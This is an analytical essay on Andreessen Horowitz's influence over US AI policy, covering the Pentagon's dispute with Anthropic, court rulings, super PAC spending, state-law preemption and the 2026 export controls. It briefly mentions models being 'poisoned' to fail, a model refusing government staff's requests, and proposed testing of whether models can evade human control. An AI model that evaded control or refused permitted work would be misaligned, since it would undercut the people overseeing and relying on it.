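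Michael was right that depending on one supplier was dangerous, and he told the audience that he was bringing in others. The shutdown scenario is much less convincing, because Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see, alter or switch off a model that the military is running. The two disputed limits existed only as written terms. A model can still refuse a request because of its training, as staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered in 2025 with the commercial version of Claude. But the military had a special version and could test each model for refusals before using it.

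By March, most of the restrictions Michael described on stage were also no longer in dispute. The court record does not show what the executive meant by the question about the raid. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Michael went further on the All-In podcast on 6 March, three days after the summit. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported his concern that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. Michael also said he wanted every leading AI company on the same terms. According to Semafor, he told the hosts he didn't want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with Claude, but Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets. This was a far narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced a week earlier.

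### Anthropic's case

Anthropic did work with the military. It allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, and had an agreement worth up to $200 million. In his public refusal, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

He thought Claude was too unreliable to kill people without supervision, and a manufacturer is usually well placed to judge that about its own product. He justified the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be able to lawfully gather scattered records about someone, and AI can combine such records into detailed pictures of the lives of millions of people at once.

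The surveillance argument is easier to dispute because it is mainly about the law. Michael has a good point that Congress should fix the law, and his reply resembles a16z's own preference for regulating uses through existing statutes. But a seller doesn't have to wait for Congress before declining a sale, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer made the same point to the judges, saying the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs.

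Anthropic's defenders included groups that often disagree with each other. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Trade associations also backed the company in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

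Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the case for the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he objected to letting a supplier the military depends on control lawful uses of its product, because commanders then can't be sure what they have.

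This is a good reason to replace Anthropic, but a much weaker reason to forbid other companies from dealing with it. Two weeks after the summit, *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind* (Hoffman, 2026) quoted Ulevitch saying he couldn't imagine putting himself in Amodei's situation. Ulevitch's firm had invested in OpenAI and xAI, the Anthropic rivals that Michael brought into classified work.

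### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing them and had given it no proper chance to respond first. She also noted that the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

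The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology fell within Hegseth's responsibility, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Much of the disagreement seems to be about how far judges should defer to the Pentagon on security.

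The Washington ruling concerned a different law, so it didn't overturn Lin's, but it left Anthropic excluded from the military's systems. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

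### Karp's warning

Karp spoke to Boyle in a session recorded as The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026). He predicted that AI companies would be nationalized if they took away white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. He said the people losing those jobs would mostly be educated Democrats, while the military is the one institution that Americans of every kind revere. A company that offended both groups would, in his view, have enemies in both parties, and politicians would find that seizing its technology won votes. He used a slur meaning "stupid" for anyone in Silicon Valley who couldn't see this.

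Karp saw the wealth tax as an early sign. He thought everyone knew it wouldn't help the poor, and that it was popular because it would hurt the rich. He wanted AI companies to do as Hollywood did with film ratings and agree on their own rules before Washington imposed worse ones. The companies would need some plan for displaced office workers, and on military questions they would by default favor whatever brings soldiers home safely.

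He conceded that the privacy questions were real, and asked what privacy means when software can infer what people do at home. He also thought Silicon Valley was right to want a discussion that didn't treat a language model like a bullet.

This is plausible as a political forecast. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, a week before Karp spoke, would have given the government much of what it would get from nationalization without having to own the company. But that threat came out of a contract negotiation, not the anger of office workers. Helping the military would also do nothing for a laid-off accountant, so it would remove at most half of the danger Karp described. And companies that give in to the Pentagon because they fear a takeover lose some of the independence they are trying to protect.

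Karp had business reasons to want a settlement. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that Palantir's platform uses outside models, including Claude, and that a ban could force the company to rework the platform in the middle of its contracts. Karp told Boyle that he was personally involved in the talks and wanted to stay involved.

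### From deregulator to customer

In 2025, Vance presented the government as an obstacle that the administration was removing, and asked little of the companies except that they build in America. In 2026, Michael was still removing obstacles, and promised startups fixed prices, short lists of requirements and faster answers, even when the answer was no. But he also represented the Pentagon as a customer with its own terms, and Hegseth had backed those terms with penalties that extended well beyond the Pentagon's contracts.

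The administration did this without any new AI law. Hegseth had issued a memo on 9 January requiring "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts. The developer rules that a16z opposes would normally cover every company in the same position and give them time to prepare, whereas Hegseth singled out one company and gave it three days. A founder who hopes to sell to the military would arguably find that harder to plan for than a testing requirement.

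Vance said at the 2025 summit that it was time to align the interests of technology companies with those of the United States, but he did not say who would decide what the country's interests were. Hegseth made that decision in Anthropic's case, and the courts are still considering whether he was allowed to.

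## What a16z wanted from AI policy and what it got

Much of what Vance promised at the 2025 summit was on a list a16z had published eight months earlier. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups as a political interest distinct from the largest technology companies. They asked for more nuclear power, factories built around automation and AI, and a defense industry remade by new companies. They also asked for more high-skilled immigration, which Vance did not offer.

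They believed that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by persuading the government to write rules that no newcomer can meet. Only one of their complaints was about AI regulation. They said agencies were getting permission to hobble AI with investigations and threats, as, in their view, agencies had already done to crypto. They promised to support politicians who backed startups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of party.

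In its later roadmap for federal AI legislation, the firm is much more specific and accepts some duties for AI companies. Developers of base models, the general models on which others build products, would have to publish who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports and the terms of use. Less powerful models would be exempt. The firm compares this to a nutrition label, but a nutrition label lists things people worry about, such as sugar and salt, while a16z's list leaves out safety test results.

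The firm had been more hostile in April 2025, when Axios (2025) reported that it was calling the transparency proposals then before legislators unconstitutional and uniquely harmful to startups. But it also offered a transparency proposal of its own.

The child-safety duties are more demanding. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. For teenagers, companies would have to offer parental controls, make clear that the AI is neither a human nor a therapist, and have a plan for users who talk about suicide. On catastrophic risks, a16z suggests a federal office could test whether models help with biological or nuclear attacks, or can evade human control. It does not say developers would have to give the office their models for testing, or withhold a model that did badly.

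The roadmap also calls for Congress to govern how companies develop models and for states to police harmful uses. In an earlier statement, a16z had asked for federal laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models, because complying with many states' laws takes a startup's engineers away from its product. That burden is real, but the division would also move authority over the rules a16z most dislikes from state legislatures, which were passing them, to Congress, which had not.

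### Lobbying, campaign money and former partners

a16z lobbies a lot for a venture firm. According to The American Bazaar, it spent slightly more during part of 2025 than the $1.40 million reported by the venture industry's own trade association. General Catalyst, another large venture firm, reported $500,000 for the same period, and Sequoia reported $120,000. Technology companies spend far more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined.

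By May 2026, though, a16z and its founders had given more than $115 million to federal campaigns and committees, more than any other known donor in the midterms. Latin Times, citing a New York Times count, put George Soros at $102.9 million and Elon Musk at $85 million. Much of a16z's money was for crypto rather than AI.

a16z pursues its AI policy goals mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Fortune (2025) reported that it would follow the approach of David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua,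 2026). *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that the main super PAC raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from a16z and its founders.

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not get a friendlier member of Congress. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

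Leading the Future did worse in the November general election. Its Republican arm and a super PAC that supports data centers spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. The Republican arm's candidate also lost in Montana, where it had spent about $590,000. But in Florida, the network's Democratic arm backed Representative Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican supported by Public First.

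These results are weak evidence of how well the money works, because so little of it went to close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told him that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. On election night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, in which Democrats won control of Congress.

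Fairshake, the crypto network that a16z also funds and that served as the model for the AI networks, had similar results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC gets much of its power from politicians' fear of it, so a result like that can reduce its influence as well as lose it seats.

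People who used to work at a16z have probably mattered more than the ads. Sriram Krishnan left the firm to become a senior White House adviser on AI. By July 2026 he had announced his departure, but Sacks said he would keep advising from outside, according to a dossier by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. Scott Kupor, a managing partner for more than 16 years, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which handles civil service hiring rules and has little to do with AI law. Andreessen sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can advise but not make rules.

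*Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) described the firm as a key adviser on AI to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. This establishes that a16z had access, but whether the access changed anything depends on the particular decision and on what would have happened without the firm.

### Biden's AI order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies training the largest models to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Andreessen's view that the administration would "enshrine basically an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies able to comply. That was a large exaggeration, because the order didn't require anyone to get a license to compete with those companies.

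Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as a16z had wanted. The repeal would very likely have happened even if a16z had stayed out of politics. Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel the order, more than a month before Andreessen criticized it at the 2024 summit and seven months before he and Horowitz endorsed Trump. Other Republicans and technology trade groups also wanted it repealed.

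a16z had a better chance to influence the next policy, the administration's AI Action Plan. The firm sent recommendations, and Krishnan was in the White House while officials wrote the plan. Published in July 2025, it encouraged open-source AI, which a16z had long defended. Meta and many academic researchers had defended it too, so one can say only that a16z was advocating for it to the right people at the right time.

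### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and submit to outside audits, and the state could have sued them over catastrophes. a16z campaigned hard against it. The firm said the bill would hurt startups and open-source AI, although hardly any startup spends $100 million on training a model. The more serious worry was that large developers, if liable for what others did with their models, might stop releasing them openly, which would hurt startups that modify those models. Amendments reduced that risk but didn't remove it.

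The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed it. So had Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress, who probably had more influence with a Democratic governor than a16z did. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. a16z had made a similar argument, as had many other critics.

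Nothing connects the veto to the summit. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill about a week after the 2024 event, and Newsom was not on the agenda.

The victory was also partial. A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which requires developers of highly advanced models to publish transparency and safety reports. It is much milder than SB 1047, but it still regulates developers, and most of the leading ones are in California.

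### The campaign against state AI laws

Federal preemption is the issue on which a16z has tried hardest to change the law. In a conversation it published about the 2025 fight, its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, said there was probably no more important debate in AI policy than the one about the roles of the states and the federal government.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium went further than a16z's own principles because it would have blocked many state laws on the use of AI, which the firm says states should be free to pass. It also fell short of them because it would not have created the national standard that the firm says should replace state rules on AI development.

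The largest technology companies wanted the moratorium, and Senator Ted Cruz championed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced a vote to remove it, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Still, a16z, much larger companies and the White House together could not save the moratorium. The administration tried again that December with the annual defense bill, but failed.

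The 2025 summit took place two months before the House vote, but none of Vance's specific promises there concerned state AI laws.

On 11 December 2025, Trump did what he could without Congress by signing an executive order on state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over those laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), written for the watchdog group The Midas Project, says that a16z successfully pushed for the order. The firm wanted federal action against state laws and had the access to ask for it. But Sacks had made preemption a personal cause and several larger companies also wanted it, so the evidence doesn't show that a16z deserves all or even most of the credit.

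An executive order can't repeal a state law. Nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter against efforts to curtail such laws, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said his state had a right to protect consumers from AI, according to The Daily Upside. In 2026, lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills.

The White House sent Congress a framework for a national law on 20 March 2026 and asked for a bill by the end of the year. The law firm Proskauer reported that Blackburn was circulating a rival 291-page draft. The framework came out 17 days after the 2026 summit, but Trump's order had already called for it in December.

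By June, supporters of preemption in Congress had to offer more in return for it. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would freeze state laws for three years instead of ten, and would require transparency and outside audits. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar bargain. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious accidents, or pay penalties.

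In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called one such bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal safety framework for advanced AI anyone had proposed. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws.

This trade is uncomfortable for a16z. The 2025 moratorium included no requirements for developers, while the 2026 proposals would create a national standard made largely of the developer rules the firm has spent three years opposing. Startups would mostly avoid those rules because the heaviest duties fall on large developers. If a16z is mainly concerned about startups, it should find the trade fairly attractive.

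### June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic took both models offline until 1 July.

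A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the security concern did not justify export controls. In an open letter, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives agreed that the restrictions could help America's adversaries more than hurt them. They judged the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*).

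The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) described swift opposition to an abrupt change of policy. In October, an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. The written order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a company that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will not feel very free to refuse a "voluntary" review.

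This is much harsher than Biden's order, which never removed a model from sale. Andreessen and Horowitz had accused Biden of building a cartel, and they supported Trump partly to protect AI from the government.

Some of the June policy resembles a16z's roadmap, which also calls for federal testing of dangerous capabilities. But the firm wanted policy to follow "evidence, not headlines", and it argued that AI adds no new cyber risk on balance because it helps attackers and defenders alike. The administration clearly did not accept that this was true of Mythos.

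Officials seem to have imposed the controls because they became frightened. Bullock dates the change in the administration's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities, after months in which officials had dismissed such risks. a16z had been persuasive while the White House saw AI mainly as an industry to promote. Once the White House also saw AI as a weapon, security officials had a stronger claim on the president's attention. a16z may have been content with the controls, since it owns part of OpenAI and they hit OpenAI's main rival, but the limits on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 make that less plausible.

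There is no known public statement by a16z about the June order or the export controls. If the firm said nothing, its silence contrasts sharply with Andreessen's outburst over a much milder order two years earlier. A firm that depends on access to an administration has an obvious reason not to attack it publicly, though a16z may have objected in private.

### Whom the firm speaks for

Critics take the June restrictions as proof of a16z's real motives. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) recalled that Andreessen and Horowitz had cited the Little Tech agenda to justify supporting Trump, and concluded that they had wanted access and power all along. The restrictions are weak evidence for this, because someone who sincerely backed Trump to protect AI but misjudged him would have ended up in the same position.

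Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes the broader charge that a small group of companies and investors is buying influence over its own regulation. It counts more than $180 million in donations before the midterms, and says that the industry's earlier spending on Trump's incoming administration brought clear "returns". But the total combines donors who disagree, including Anthropic, whose money went to groups that want stronger safeguards.

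Johnston criticizes a16z's investments. The 18 he surveyed include companion apps linked to suicide and a company that runs fake social media accounts for advertisers. He argues that many of these companies knowingly broke the rules. This is awkward for a16z, which tells legislators to rely on existing law but has profited from companies accused of ignoring it.

The firm answers that startups have nobody else to lobby for them. Large companies can afford their own lobbyists, and Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that government had turned against startups partly because startups "do not show up in Washington DC". They said the firm takes no part in fights that don't affect Little Tech. In the roadmap, a16z adds that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if a boom in unsafe products ended in a crash.

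This has some merit. Exemptions for less powerful models would help small companies more than large ones, and so would the roadmap's proposed public institute, which would lend startups computing power and data.

But a16z also owns part of OpenAI, a company worth close to $1 trillion, and Leading the Future's other principal donors are OpenAI's president and his wife. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, dismissed the agenda when it was a week old. Andreessen and Horowitz's objection to regulators who stop big companies from buying startups supports his view. Such sales pay founders and their investors well but leave the incumbent with one fewer competitor, so on this issue the agenda puts venture capitalists' interests ahead of competition.
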